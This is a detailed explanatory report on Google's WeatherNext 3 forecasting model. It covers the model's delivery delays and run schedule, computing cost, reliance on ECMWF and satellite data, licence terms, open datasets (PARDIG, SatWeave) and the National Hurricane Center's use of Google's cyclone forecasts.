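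The formula can fail badly for rain. If 60 ensemble members are dry and four have 10 mm of rain, both percentiles are zero, so the formula gives a standard deviation of zero when the true value is about 2.4 mm. A developer who relied on the estimate might think a dry day was certain, when the ensemble gave a 6% chance of heavy rain.

Open-Meteo's *Google WeatherNext 2 API* offered all 64 ensemble members from the previous model, but the company had to estimate cloud cover from humidity and fill in the hours between six-hourly forecasts. WeatherNext 3 supplies cloud cover and hourly values directly.

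Brightband, a company whose live comparison of weather models Google cited at the launch, also works with WeatherNext 3's forecasts. In its launch post, Google doesn't name any energy company, grid operator or other business that uses the data. It's also unclear whether Carrier, which Google Cloud named as an early customer for the first models, has moved to the new one. Google doesn't publish a list of the people and companies it approves, so there may be many more users.

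## When a forecast reaches users

Google wrote in its launch post that physics-based models "carry a six-hour data lag" and offered live satellite images as the remedy. An interim run of WeatherNext 3 reaches users 7 hours and 10 minutes after its initialization time. This delay can be consistent with Google's claim, because a run's initialization time is not the time of its newest data.

### Why a run looks older than it is

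Each run starts from the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adds satellite mosaics from that moment and the next five hours. Google labels the run with the time of the atmospheric state, so the newest image is always five hours later than the label.

In the 14 UTC example from Rasp and colleagues, the newest mosaic is from 13 UTC, so the run is labelled 08 UTC and starts from ECMWF's two-hour forecast for that time. With the delivery times that Google and ECMWF publish, the run goes like this:

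| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Moment that ECMWF's analysis describes |
| 08:00 | Nominal start of the run |
| 11:40 | ECMWF delivers the 06 UTC analysis |
| 13:00 | Time of the newest satellite images |
| About 14:00 | The 13 UTC mosaic is ready and the run can start |
| 15:10 | The forecast reaches Cloud Storage |
| 15:25 | The forecast reaches BigQuery and Earth Engine |

The delay of 7 hours and 10 minutes has three parts: five hours between the forecast's labeled time and its newest image, about an hour to collect the images and build the mosaic, and 70 minutes to run the model and deliver the result. When the forecast appears, its newest image is a little over two hours old.

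The rest of the starting data is older. The forecast that arrives at 15:10 takes its winds and pressures from an analysis for 06 UTC, more than nine hours earlier. ECMWF also uses some observations made up to three hours after 06 UTC in that analysis. When the run labelled 11 UTC arrives at 18:10, its analysis is more than 12 hours old. The satellite images give the model more recent data on cloud and water vapour, but it can only infer more recent winds from them.

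About seven of the hours that each run forecasts have already passed when it arrives. Users therefore depend on the operational lead time, which is the time between a forecast's arrival and the moment it describes. In the run that arrives at 15:10 UTC, the forecast for 20:00 UTC is nominally 12 hours ahead but gives less than five hours' notice.

For some variables, WeatherNext 3 did not beat its predecessor six hours ahead. Rasp and colleagues play this down because nobody can use a six-hour forecast that takes seven hours to arrive. That is fair, but they also found occasional shortfalls at 12 hours, and users do receive those forecasts in time.

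For developers, the labels are mainly confusing. At 15:30 UTC, the newest run in BigQuery will be dated 08 UTC, even when everything is working normally.

### The delivery schedule

Google publishes target times for each service, and ECMWF does the same for its subscribers. Measured from the nominal start, the delays are:

| Forecast | Reach | Where it arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3, interim run | 48 hours | Cloud Storage | 7 h 10 min |
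| WeatherNext 3, interim run | 48 hours | BigQuery, Earth Engine | 7 h 25 min |
| WeatherNext 3, main run | 15 days | Cloud Storage | 7 h 45 min |
| WeatherNext 3, main run | 15 days | BigQuery, Earth Engine | 8 h 10 min |
| WeatherNext 2 | 15 days | Cloud Storage | 6 h 50 min |
| WeatherNext 2 | 15 days | BigQuery, Earth Engine | 7 h 30 min |
| ENS and AIFS ENS, 00 and 12 UTC | 15 days | Subscribers' servers | 6 h 40 min (start) to 7 h 40 min (day 15) |
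| ENS and AIFS ENS, 06 and 18 UTC | 6 days | Subscribers' servers | From 6 h 40 min |

Google's delivery times usually vary by 15 minutes. They occasionally shift by an hour or more, which Google attributes to late satellite or analysis data. The delivery targets were the same in November as in September.

New forecasts arrive at uneven intervals because main runs take longer than interim runs. On Cloud Storage, the 11 UTC run is due at 18:10, the 12 UTC main run at 19:45 and the 13 UTC run at 20:10. A program that checks for new data at a quarter past each hour would find nothing new at 19:15 and two runs at 20:15.

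WeatherNext 3's forecast from 00 UTC is due on Cloud Storage at 07:45, later than the one from the previous model, WeatherNext 2, which is due at 06:50. An energy trader in Europe who has to plan the week at 07:00 UTC could use the 00 UTC run from WeatherNext 2, while the newest 15-day run from WeatherNext 3 would date from 18 UTC the previous evening. For forecasts of the next day or so, the trader would still do better with WeatherNext 3, whose 23 UTC interim run arrived at 06:10 with satellite images up to 04 UTC. Google doesn't explain the extra 55 minutes, but WeatherNext 3 has far more data to write.

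ECMWF's subscribers also get the near-term forecast sooner. They have the first three days of the 00 UTC ensembles by 06:52, almost an hour before WeatherNext 3's main run, and some arrange earlier delivery. For day 15, the gap is only five minutes. But ECMWF's 06 and 18 UTC ensembles stop at day six, while WeatherNext 3 still runs to day 15. At 14 UTC, someone who wants a forecast for ten days ahead can get one from WeatherNext 3's 06 UTC run, while the newest ENS forecast for that day is from 00 UTC.

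### Only four runs a day reach 15 days

In its release notes, Google also promises "hourly updates out to 15 days (360 hours)", but only the four main runs reach that far. The interim runs stop at 48 hours. These lengths are counted from the nominal start time, so part of each forecast has already passed when it arrives on Cloud Storage. At that point, an interim run covers just under 41 more hours and a main run about 14 days and 16 hours.

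A farmer may want to know on Wednesday whether it will rain at noon UTC on Saturday. Interim runs don't reach that far ahead, so the forecast changes only when a main run arrives, at about 01:45, 07:45, 13:45 and 19:45. Hourly updates for Saturday noon begin on Thursday evening, when the run labelled 13 UTC arrives at 20:10.

The launch post lists an air traffic controller planning flight paths among the people the model could help. Only the main runs include winds at cruising height, so the hourly interim runs would help the controller more with wind and cloud near the airport than with the route. The interim runs also lack six-hour totals of rain and sunlight, though users of the full ensemble can add up the hourly amounts in each member.

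### How much the hourly runs help

Rasp and colleagues measured the benefit of more frequent runs by comparing WeatherNext 3 forecasts from hourly runs with those from only the 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC runs. They assumed that every run took seven hours to arrive. At each moment, they scored the newest available forecast of hourly rain, using a standard error measure for probabilistic forecasts.

The hourly runs gained two to three hours of lead time over a system that starts every six hours, most clearly early in the forecast. For example, a rain forecast eight hours ahead would be about as accurate as the six-hourly system's forecast five or six hours ahead.

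How much the hourly schedule helps depends on the time of day. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert checks the chance of rain at 14:00 UTC. The newest available run is the main run from 06 UTC, so the hourly schedule makes no difference. At 18:15 UTC, the organiser can use the run labelled 11 UTC, which includes satellite images up to 16 UTC. With main runs alone, the organiser would still have the 06 UTC run, whose images end five hours earlier, at 11 UTC.

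On Google's published delivery times, the advantage averages almost exactly three hours over the day:

- none for the 25 minutes after a main run arrives
- one, two, three and four hours, for an hour each
- five hours for the 95 minutes before the next main run.

A gain of two to three hours is about what one would expect from this, so the result is believable, but it is narrower than Google's general claim about fast-developing weather. The researchers reported such a test only for rain, not for wind or temperature, and they scored the rain forecasts against IMERG, on which the model had partly trained.

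The test also doesn't show how much the satellite images contribute, because both versions used them. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained without images. Rasp and colleagues report large improvements in humidity forecasts for the middle and upper atmosphere, where satellites provide a lot of information, but they treat this only as a hint.

### When to use radar instead

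The hourly runs are most useful for decisions made a few hours to about a day and a half ahead. They could help a city decide in the afternoon whether to put road crews on standby overnight, or a festival decide in the morning whether to move the evening's events indoors. In both cases, a new forecast can arrive in time to change the plan.

The forecasts are a poor guide to the next hour or two. A thunderstorm that forms at 13:20 UTC first appears in the 14 UTC mosaic, and the forecast that uses that mosaic arrives at 16:10, almost three hours after the storm began. Many thunderstorms are over by then. Radar, by contrast, detects rain within minutes.

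WeatherNext 3 also starts each live forecast without any direct estimate of where rain is falling, because IMERG and PARDIG data arrive too late. The model has to infer the current rain from cloud images and ECMWF's data.

Anyone deciding whether to stop a football match or close an underpass should therefore use a radar-based forecast, along with official warnings. MetNet, Google's own short-range model, serves the same purpose. Google says the latest version uses geostationary satellites to extend such forecasts around the world, which matters most in places without radar.

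Radar-based forecasts and global models are both useful for predicting rain between about three and 12 hours ahead. Radar shows where the rain is now, but assuming it will move with the wind works less well as old storms fade and new ones form. A global model can predict some of those changes.

### How much computing it takes

The model needs little computing power for a global forecast. If the 6.3 minutes that one member takes on four TPUs, Google's AI chips, cover a full 15-day forecast, the whole ensemble takes:

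64 members × 4 chips × 6.3 minutes ≈ 1,613 chip-minutes, or about 27 chip-hours

An interim run needs eight of the model's six-hour steps, compared with 60 for a main run, so it should take about 3.6 chip-hours. Four main runs and 20 interim runs add up to about 180 chip-hours a day, equivalent to seven or eight chips running constantly. Google has to use many more chips at once to deliver each run on time. With 256 chips, it could produce all 64 members of a main run in 6.3 minutes.

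The neural network seems to account for only a small part of the delay. The data for a main run are ready about six hours after its nominal start, and the forecast arrives an hour and 45 minutes later. Much of that time probably goes on preparing the inputs, calculating the statistics and writing the files, although Google doesn't give a breakdown.

Extending all 24 daily runs to 15 days would raise the total to about 645 chip-hours a day, or 27 chips running constantly. That is still modest for a company of Google's size, so computing alone probably doesn't explain the 48-hour limit. Longer interim runs would also more than triple the surface data to store and deliver. The benefit would be small, because a few more hours of satellite images improve a forecast for next week much less than one for tomorrow.

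Google used more computing to train the two copies of the network, about 4.8 chip-years on one type of TPU and 8.9 on a newer type. Each copy took almost a week. At the estimated rate, a year of forecasts would use about 7.5 chip-years on a third type. The chips differ in speed, so these figures can't be compared directly, but running the service for a few years could take as much computing as creating the model.

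None of this includes the cost of the starting data. WeatherNext 3 is cheap to run partly because other organisations do the expensive work of producing that data. ECMWF runs its physics model on a supercomputer to produce each analysis, and public agencies build, launch and operate the satellites.

### Reliance on public agencies

WeatherNext 3 gets its satellite images from three sources:

- **United States:** GOES-18 and GOES-19, which belong to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)
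- **Europe:** Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11, which the European satellite agency EUMETSAT operates
- **Japan:** Himawari-8 and Himawari-9, which the Japan Meteorological Agency operates.

Google's contribution is to combine the satellite images quickly, and its mosaic is ready in just under an hour. NOAA's *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery*, a similar public product, takes two to three hours. NOAA's images are sharper, at about 3 km, but they cover four spectral bands instead of the 11 that WeatherNext 3 uses, and they don't extend beyond 60° north or south. Using them would make the newest image one to two hours older, which could cancel much of the benefit of hourly runs.

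Most other observations, including those from weather balloons, ground stations and polar-orbiting satellites, reach a live run only through ECMWF. ECMWF recorded in its log of observation changes that a cybersecurity incident at a South African data hub interrupted balloon and station reports for almost three weeks in early 2025. The loss affected the kind of analysis that WeatherNext 3 now starts from, and Google couldn't have filled the gap with satellite images alone.

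ECMWF also checks the data. In March 2025, it stopped using an instrument on one US satellite for more than three weeks because the quality of its data had fallen. WeatherNext 3 benefits from ECMWF's checks on the data in the analysis, but Google has to check its own mosaics for faulty images.

### When an input is late or missing

Main runs have the least slack if ECMWF data is late. The analysis for 06 UTC is due from ECMWF at 11:40, and the last mosaic the run needs is ready at about 12:00. If the analysis were more than 20 minutes late, the main run would probably have to wait. Most interim runs have more slack, because the ECMWF data they need arrives an hour or more earlier.

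Google's guides don't describe replacing a missing analysis with a longer forecast from the previous analysis. Google could in principle do this, but it trained the model only on ECMWF forecasts of up to five hours.

In *PARDIG*, Shalev, Rasp and colleagues (2026) tracked every estimate that Google's live precipitation system published on 7 November 2026. The system uses the same mosaics and ECMWF data as WeatherNext 3, but it estimates recent rain instead of forecasting it. The 22 UTC run had to wait for slow satellite processing, so its estimates came slightly later than the others. Over the day, estimates arrived an average of 4.9 hours after the weather they described. For WeatherNext 3, Google publishes target times but no similar record of actual deliveries.

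A failed satellite is a bigger problem. ECMWF stopped receiving wind and radiance data from Himawari-9 on 11 October 2025. It began using data from Himawari-8 on 3 November, 23 days later, and Himawari-9 returned on 26 November. According to NOAA's *Geostationary Imagery*, Himawari-8 remains on standby.

The same failure today could affect WeatherNext 3 in two ways. The mosaic would lose its images of East Asia, Australia and the western Pacific, and the ECMWF analysis would lose data from the same satellite. Google lists both Himawari satellites as sources, so it may be able to switch to the spare quickly.

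If images from one region were missing, the accuracy of the forecast would be hard to predict. The model was trained partly without images, because they don't exist for the training years before 2016, and Google filled the gap with average values. But this happened only in the earlier stages of training, on coarser grids, and Rasp and colleagues don't report a test with one region missing.

Planned replacements should matter less. The training images come from several generations of satellites, so the model has already seen such changes.

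### When ECMWF changes its system

A change in the analysis can make forecasts worse even when every file arrives on time. ECMWF's upgrade in May changed the analysis, and in July Google was still only considering a fix for WeatherNext 2. Users waited 16 weeks after the upgrade for WeatherNext 3, which was ready for the new analysis.

Google says the upgrade does not affect WeatherNext 3. The model had trained on just over five months of data from the new system: 16 weeks from ECMWF's test period, starting on 20 January, and seven weeks from after the switch. That is a small share of the ten years of ECMWF operational data in the training set, and none of it covers July to mid-January. Still, the model performed well in Google's live test in July and August, which is some evidence that five months was enough.

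Google also designed the training so that it could add recent data with little extra training. The early stages used data only up to the end of 2022, and the last two added newer data. Those two stages made up 5,000 of about 591,000 training steps, although each of those steps took more computing than the early ones because the grid was finer. Google could probably adapt the model to another ECMWF upgrade by repeating just those two stages.

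Timing would then be the main difficulty. ECMWF made test data available almost four months before the May upgrade, which would have been enough time to retrain a model, but Google didn't release an updated WeatherNext 2 before the upgrade. If Google updates WeatherNext 3 before the next one, users may not notice the change. Otherwise, a company that relies on the forecasts should compare them with its own measurements in the weeks after the upgrade, especially if it has added corrections based on the model's past errors.

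## Licences, terms and what Google has opened

Google has opened some parts of WeatherNext 3 and kept others closed. A user might want the live forecasts, the past forecasts, the model itself or the observations behind it, and the terms differ for each:

| What a user wants | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Live forecasts | Free with Google's approval, but with limits on republishing |
| Past forecasts | CC BY 4.0, with Google's approval for access |
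| The model | Not released; Google offers only earlier models |
| Satellite mosaics and precipitation estimates | Public datasets (SatWeave and PARDIG) |

CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, lets people copy, change and republish material, even for profit, if they credit the source, link to the licence and point out any changes.

### The one-hour rule

Google licenses data under CC BY 4.0 once the time they relate to is at least an hour in the past. Until then, its experimental real-time terms apply.

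For a forecast, the hour starts at the time being forecast. If a run predicts 18°C in Nairobi at 12:00 UTC on Friday, the real-time terms cover that figure until 13:00 UTC that day, however old the run is. After that, anyone who has the figure can publish or sell it.

Each run therefore becomes free under CC BY 4.0 hour by hour. The last value in the main run from 00 UTC on 1 December is for 00:00 on 16 December and becomes free at 01:00 that day. Some values are already free when they arrive, such as those for 09:00 to 14:00 in the run labelled 08 UTC, which reaches Cloud Storage at 15:10.

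The limit was much longer in June 2025, when Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) set it at 48 hours. A temperature forecast for noon on Friday would have stayed restricted until Sunday. An older Google guide to WeatherNext 2 also gives 48 hours, but describes the free data as "forecasts more than 48 hours old". That could be read to mean that a whole 15-day forecast becomes free two days after Google issues it, which isn't how the terms define the limit.

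The shorter limit helps people who want to look back at a forecast soon after the event. If a river floods in the morning, a newspaper can show that afternoon how much rain the model had predicted. The shorter limit doesn't help a website that wants to publish tomorrow's weather.

CC BY 4.0 also allows approved users to pass on past forecasts, so a university could republish part of the archive for people who have never applied to Google for access.

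### What users can do with live forecasts

Google's June 2025 terms set out the rules for live data in detail. Google has since changed the time limit and may have changed other clauses, so a company should check the current terms before building a product.

Those terms allow commercial use. Users can use the live forecasts for "any internal purpose" without paying a royalty, which would cover an energy trader or an airline planning its own operations. They can also share the data with companies they control and with contractors who need it. They can give it to named people for education, but those people can't pass it on.

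Publishing is harder. Users can share what Google calls a value-added service, which must be based on the forecasts and serve a specific purpose that the data alone can't. Changing the colours or format, cutting out a region or choosing certain hours isn't enough, because Google still treats the result as unmodified data. If someone could easily recover the original figures from the product, the user can supply it only to known customers, for their own internal use.

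In practice, the June 2025 terms would probably work out like this:

| Use of a live forecast | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| A power company predicts its own wind output | Yes |
| A public app advises farmers whether to spray crops today, without exposing the data | Yes |
| A consultancy sells a risk model that contains recoverable forecast values | Yes, to known customers who don't share it |
| A news site publishes a coloured map of tomorrow's temperatures | No |
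| A company passes on the figures through its own API | No |

Open-Meteo offers the WeatherNext 3 mean and percentiles through an API. Google invites people to ask about uses that its terms don't allow, so Open-Meteo may have separate permission. Google may also have relaxed the terms since June 2025.

Under the real-time terms, people who live in Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or certain Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine can't use the live data, and nobody can offer a service based on it there. A farming app that uses the live data would therefore have to block users in Indonesia, which is in one of the regions that Google presented in its launch post as benefiting most from the 5 km forecasts. The exclusion doesn't apply to data under CC BY 4.0.

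### Who bears the risk

Users carry nearly all the risk of a bad forecast. Google gives no warranty, rules out liability for losses and limits its total liability to $500. If an electricity company lost $50,000 because the forecast missed a calm night, it could recover at most $500, and quite possibly nothing. If someone sues over a company's weather product, the company also has to cover Google's costs, except where Google is at fault.

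Anyone who publishes findings or a product based on live data must add a notice that the data is "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, which recommends the forecasts to grid operators. The notice doesn't stop operators from using the forecasts, but it makes clear that they must check whether the forecasts are good enough.

Google can also change the terms, usually with 14 days' notice, or start charging with at least a month's notice. Users who reject a change must stop using new live data, though they can keep offering services built on data they already have. If Google ends a user's access, for example for breaking the terms, the user must delete the live data and any services based on it, and tell customers to stop using them.

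### Which models people can run themselves

Google hasn't released WeatherNext 3's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and uses to make a forecast. In late November 2026, Google listed WeatherNext 2, its cyclone versions and the two older models, Gen and Graph, as open, but did not list WeatherNext 3.

Google released WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones on 6 August 2026, four weeks before it announced WeatherNext 3. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says anyone can build on them, including for operational forecasting. WeatherNext Cyclones, which ran during the 2025 hurricane season, is nearly the same model as WeatherNext 2, but it doesn't predict wind at 100 m. A smaller version, WeatherNext 2-mini, uses a grid of about 111 km and can run on a single TPU in a free online notebook.

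WeatherNext 2's code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and its weights are under CC BY 4.0. A national weather service could download the model, adapt it to its own region and run it every day without asking Google. It would need to test the model on current data first, because Google trained it before ECMWF's May upgrade.

Other people have already begun to adapt the models. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, kashif's *weathernext cyclones* adapts the cyclone model for a widely used software library. It comes in three versions, trained on data up to the end of 2022, 2023 or 2024. Researchers can use the first two to repeat Google's tests on the 2023 and 2024 storms with a model that wasn't trained on data from the year being tested.

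### Running a model on Google's cloud

Google also runs WeatherNext 2 as a managed service, so customers don't have to install it themselves. According to Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, customers can choose the forecast length and the number of ensemble members, and can supply their own starting data, such as the analysis from GFS, the US government's global model. The guide doesn't list WeatherNext 3 as an option.

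Customers need Google's approval for each project, separate from the approval for forecast data. They also need access to powerful Nvidia chips (the H100 or the 80 GB A100), which new customers have to request because Google's default allowance is zero.

The managed service has stricter terms than the downloadable model. Google bans customers from using WeatherNext 2 or its forecasts to develop a competing product. They also can't use the forecasts to train a similar model, except for fine-tuning that Google has authorised. The open licences have no such ban, so a start-up that wants to compete with Google can download WeatherNext 2 and run it on its own or rented hardware.

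Once WeatherNext 3's forecasts are under CC BY 4.0, a company can use them to train a rival model. Google's June 2025 terms for live data don't ban competing products either, although they restrict how users share the data.

### What researchers can reproduce

Researchers can check how accurate WeatherNext 3 is by comparing its past forecasts with their own observations, and they can publish the results. But they can't run the model to make new forecasts. This rules out several useful experiments:

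- forecasting a storm from before 2024, when the archive begins
- repeating a forecast without the satellite images, to see how much they help
- fine-tuning the station head on a dense local network of thermometers.

A well-funded team could try to rebuild the model. Rasp and colleagues describe the network's structure, all ten stages of training and how much weight Google gave to errors in each variable. ECMWF, NASA and other public bodies supply most of the training data, and Google has released its satellite mosaics and precipitation estimates.

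The team could start from WeatherNext 2's code, because WeatherNext 3 uses the same basic method. It would have to enlarge the network from 24 to 32 layers, add the finer grids and the station head, and split the work across many chips.

A rebuilt model still wouldn't be an exact copy of WeatherNext 3. Training involves random choices, and Shalev and colleagues note that Google trained the original on a slightly earlier, internal version of PARDIG. A rebuilt model could show that the method works, but it couldn't confirm every figure in Google's paper.

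Smaller experiments are more realistic. The first two training stages use a coarse 1° grid and account for about 85% of the training steps. A university with enough computing power could train two coarse models, one with satellite images and one without, and compare their forecasts. That would help show how much the images contribute, which Google's paper leaves open, although the benefit might differ on a finer grid.

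### PARDIG, the precipitation dataset

PARDIG covers the world on a grid of about 10 km, at 15-minute intervals. Google offers two versions, both under CC BY 4.0:

| | Near-real-time version | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016 to the present | 1999 to 2023 |
| Satellite images | SatWeave | An older, coarser mosaic |
| Atmospheric data | ECMWF's operational forecasts | ERA5 |
| Other input | None | Microwave readings from polar-orbiting satellites |

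The satellite radar used for PARDIG scans a strip only about 245 km wide and passes over any one place every few days. Google trained a neural network to predict the radar's readings from satellite images and atmospheric data, which are available everywhere. The network can estimate precipitation where and when the radar took no readings.

Shalev and colleagues tested PARDIG at 36,678 rain gauges against IMERG Final, the most accurate version of NASA's dataset. At about 90% of the gauges, PARDIG was better at identifying hours with at least 1 mm of rain. In the tropics and subtropics, the figure was 97%, though from only 2,841 gauges. This is strong evidence because Google didn't use any gauges to train PARDIG, while NASA uses gauge data to correct IMERG Final.

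PARDIG is also faster than IMERG Final, which comes out about three and a half months late. Google updates PARDIG every six hours, and its estimates arrive two to eight hours after the weather they describe. That is too slow for a flash flood warning, but a flood forecaster could use PARDIG in the morning to estimate how much rain fell upstream overnight. NASA's Early version of IMERG has a similar delay of about four hours.

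PARDIG does less well in some mountain areas and underestimates winter precipitation in the Alps compared with summer. The satellite's radar can miss light snow and drizzle, which may be part of the reason. The radar also does not cover latitudes beyond about 67° north or south, so the estimates for polar regions are much less certain.

Researchers who want a long record can join the two versions from 2008 onwards. Before that, the long record shows less precipitation on average, probably because there were fewer satellite observations. In a study of trends starting in 1999, this difference could look like a real increase in rainfall.

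Like IMERG, PARDIG isn't an independent check on WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts, because Google trained the model on both.

### SatWeave, the satellite dataset

The public version of SatWeave has 17 channels, six more than WeatherNext 3 uses. Google publishes live mosaics every hour, with a delay of about an hour. The archive for 2016 to 2025 has a mosaic every 30 minutes.

The archive may be more valuable to researchers than the live feed. Satellites differ in their channels and viewing angles, and anyone who trains a global model on their images has to combine the images first. SatWeave provides ten years of images that are already combined.

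PARDIG's near-real-time version uses a mosaic every 30 minutes, so outsiders who rely on the hourly public feed would have half as many images as Google's system. They can still use the archive to train a similar model.

SatWeave's licence is less clear than PARDIG's. Google's general terms put WeatherNext data under CC BY 4.0 after an hour. If those terms cover SatWeave, nearly every mosaic is free to reuse when it arrives or soon after. A company planning to sell a product based on the images should confirm this with Google first.

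### How ECMWF's policy compares

ECMWF is more open than Google with its live forecasts. It publishes forecasts from ENS and AIFS ENS as open data, which *Use of data accessed via this service* puts under CC BY 4.0 with no waiting period. A news site can publish a map of tomorrow's temperatures from AIFS ENS if it credits ECMWF, but it would probably need Google's permission to do the same with WeatherNext 3.

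| | WeatherNext 3 | ENS and AIFS ENS open data |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts | Approved users, with limits on sharing | CC BY 4.0 |
| Past forecasts | CC BY 4.0 after one hour | CC BY 4.0 |
| Surface grid | 0.05° or 0.1° | 0.25° |
| Liability | At most $500 (June 2025 terms) | None |

Google's forecasts are more detailed than the ensemble forecasts in ECMWF's open feed, which come on a 0.25° grid. A town council that wants to warn residents about ice on a particular hill would find Google's 5 km temperatures more useful, and its warning service would probably meet Google's test for a value-added service.

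Users may have to pay for delivery of openly licensed data. ECMWF requires them to sign an agreement for services connected with its data, and it can charge for those services. But anyone who has the data can pass it on, as Open-Meteo already does with ECMWF's 9 km forecasts.

ECMWF has also published the weights of earlier AIFS versions, so outsiders can run those models themselves. Google has done the same with its earlier models, but not with WeatherNext 3.

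CC BY 4.0 requires Google to credit ECMWF for the analysis that WeatherNext 3 starts from, but it doesn't require Google to release its own forecasts on the same terms.

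## Weather agencies and hurricane forecasters

Google's launch post names no weather agency that uses WeatherNext 3, and no agency seems to have announced since then that it uses the model. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, relies partly on Google's cyclone forecasts, though it started doing so with earlier models. Google's reputation in hurricane forecasting also rests mostly on those earlier models' results.

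### Which agencies use which model

| Organisation | Google model | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| NHC | WeatherNext Cyclones, WeatherNext 2 | Guidance for official forecasts since the 2025 season |
| NHC | WeatherNext 3 | Can view it on Weather Lab; use in forecasts unconfirmed |
| UK Met Office | WeatherNext Cyclones | Contributed to the research; use in forecasts unconfirmed |
| ECMWF | GraphCast | Ran it and showed the forecasts online until May 2026 |
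| Weathernews (private company) | Short-range rain forecasts for Japan | Supplied rainfall data; role in WeatherNext 3 unclear |

Rasp and colleagues thank "the experts at NHC, UKMet and WNI" in their acknowledgements but don't say what they did. UKMet is the UK Met Office, and WNI is almost certainly Weathernews. The experts may have given advice or tested the model, but this doesn't show that any of the three organizations uses WeatherNext 3 in its forecasts.

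The agencies' work on the earlier cyclone model is better documented. Google's engineers developed that model in close contact with scientists at NHC and at CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, according to Michigan Public (2025), a public radio broadcaster. Google DeepMind also credits the Met Office, and two Met Office scientists, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, co-wrote the research paper. Google mentions other "weather agencies around the world" but doesn't name them.

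Forecasters can also view WeatherNext 3 on Weather Lab, even if their agency hasn't adopted it. The site shows each ensemble member's predicted storm track on a map. In August 2026, Google added global maps of temperature, rain and wind. By 10 September, the site had WeatherNext 3 tracks for two Pacific storms, Lowell and Norbert. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami who has advised NHC, called the WeatherNext 3 ensemble "experimental" in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

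### How NHC began using Google's forecasts

In March 2025, Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson of Google DeepMind visited NHC's headquarters in Miami (Meares, 2025, *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*). Google launched Weather Lab that June, along with an experimental cyclone model for NHC's forecasters to evaluate during the hurricane season.

Until then, forecasters had generally needed two kinds of model. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, so global models were best at predicting its track. Its strength depends on much smaller processes around its core, which only fine-grid regional models could simulate well. Google trained a single model for both, using global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model therefore learned to predict a storm's strongest winds directly, even though the model's grid cells are 28 km across. Google says it is still an open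 question why such a coarse model predicts strength so accurately.

Google's model had its first big test in August 2025, with Hurricane Erin. It had the best forecasts of both track and strength for the first three days, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). The figures came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiles scores for the main hurricane models.

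NHC had planned to test AI models in 2025. But as its forecasters gained experience with the models, they began using them as guidance for official forecasts, according to the National Weather Service, NHC's parent agency. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), NHC's official review of the season, describes 2025 as the first year NHC used AI-based models in live operations. It adds that forecasts from some of the models did not always arrive in time for routine use.

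### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa was hard to forecast when it formed in the Caribbean in October 2025, because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed widely about its path. On 24 October, while Melissa was still a tropical storm, NHC predicted that it would cross western Jamaica as a major hurricane. Melissa struck Jamaica four days later as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. NHC's forecast of its position was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 km).

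In a presentation on the season, NOAA rated Google's model the top performer for Melissa's track. It was about as accurate as NHC's official forecast or slightly more so, and considerably more accurate than every other individual model. NHC's five-day errors for the storm were about half their average for 2020 to 2024.

Google DeepMind says its model helped NHC predict Melissa's landfall and rapid strengthening, which gave people time to prepare. That is plausible, since NHC's forecasters were using the model by then and it did well. But nobody can say how much it changed the official forecast, because no version of that forecast was made without it.

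It is also unclear which Google model to credit, because Google switched from WeatherNext Cyclones to WeatherNext 2 sometime in October. This probably matters little, because Rasp and colleagues found that the two perform almost identically on cyclones.

### The official scores for 2025

After each season, NHC compares every forecast with its best estimate of what the storm did. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. For Google's model, NHC scored the ensemble average. It compared models only on forecasts that all of them had made.

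| Lead time | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: Google | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 51 km | 51 km |
| 2 days | 91 km | 77 km | 76 km | 72 km |
| 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 97 km | 84 km |
| 4 days | 211 km | 207 km | 144 km | 105 km |
| 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 207 km | 162 km |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that Google "slightly outperformed" NHC in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. This is an understatement, because Google's errors were 15% to 18% lower from one to three days. At five days, NHC was a little more accurate. In the eastern Pacific, Google and NHC were about equally accurate at one day, but Google was much more accurate at four and five days.

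The other individual models were further behind. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the average error was 190 km for ECMWF's physics-based model and 238 km for GFS, the US global model.

Google had no such lead on strength, which NHC measures by a storm's maximum sustained wind. In the Atlantic, their forecasts were about equally accurate one to four days ahead, and both had an average error of 27 km/h at three days. In the eastern Pacific, NHC was more accurate at every lead time. Its average error at three days was 19 km/h, compared with 24 km/h for Google.

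Even so, matching NHC on storm strength in the Atlantic was notable for an AI model. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but it forecast storm strength less accurately than a simple estimate from past storms, according to Lowry. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the AI ensemble.

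Google's forecasts weren't available early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. One of those five, Erick, hit southern Mexico after strengthening much faster than NHC had predicted. Including such a difficult storm might have changed the results.

### The paper in *Nature*

Google published its research on the cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in *Nature* on 6 August 2026. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model matched the accuracy of other leading models more than a day further ahead. Its three-day forecasts of track, strength and the extent of strong winds were about as accurate as the other models' two-day forecasts.

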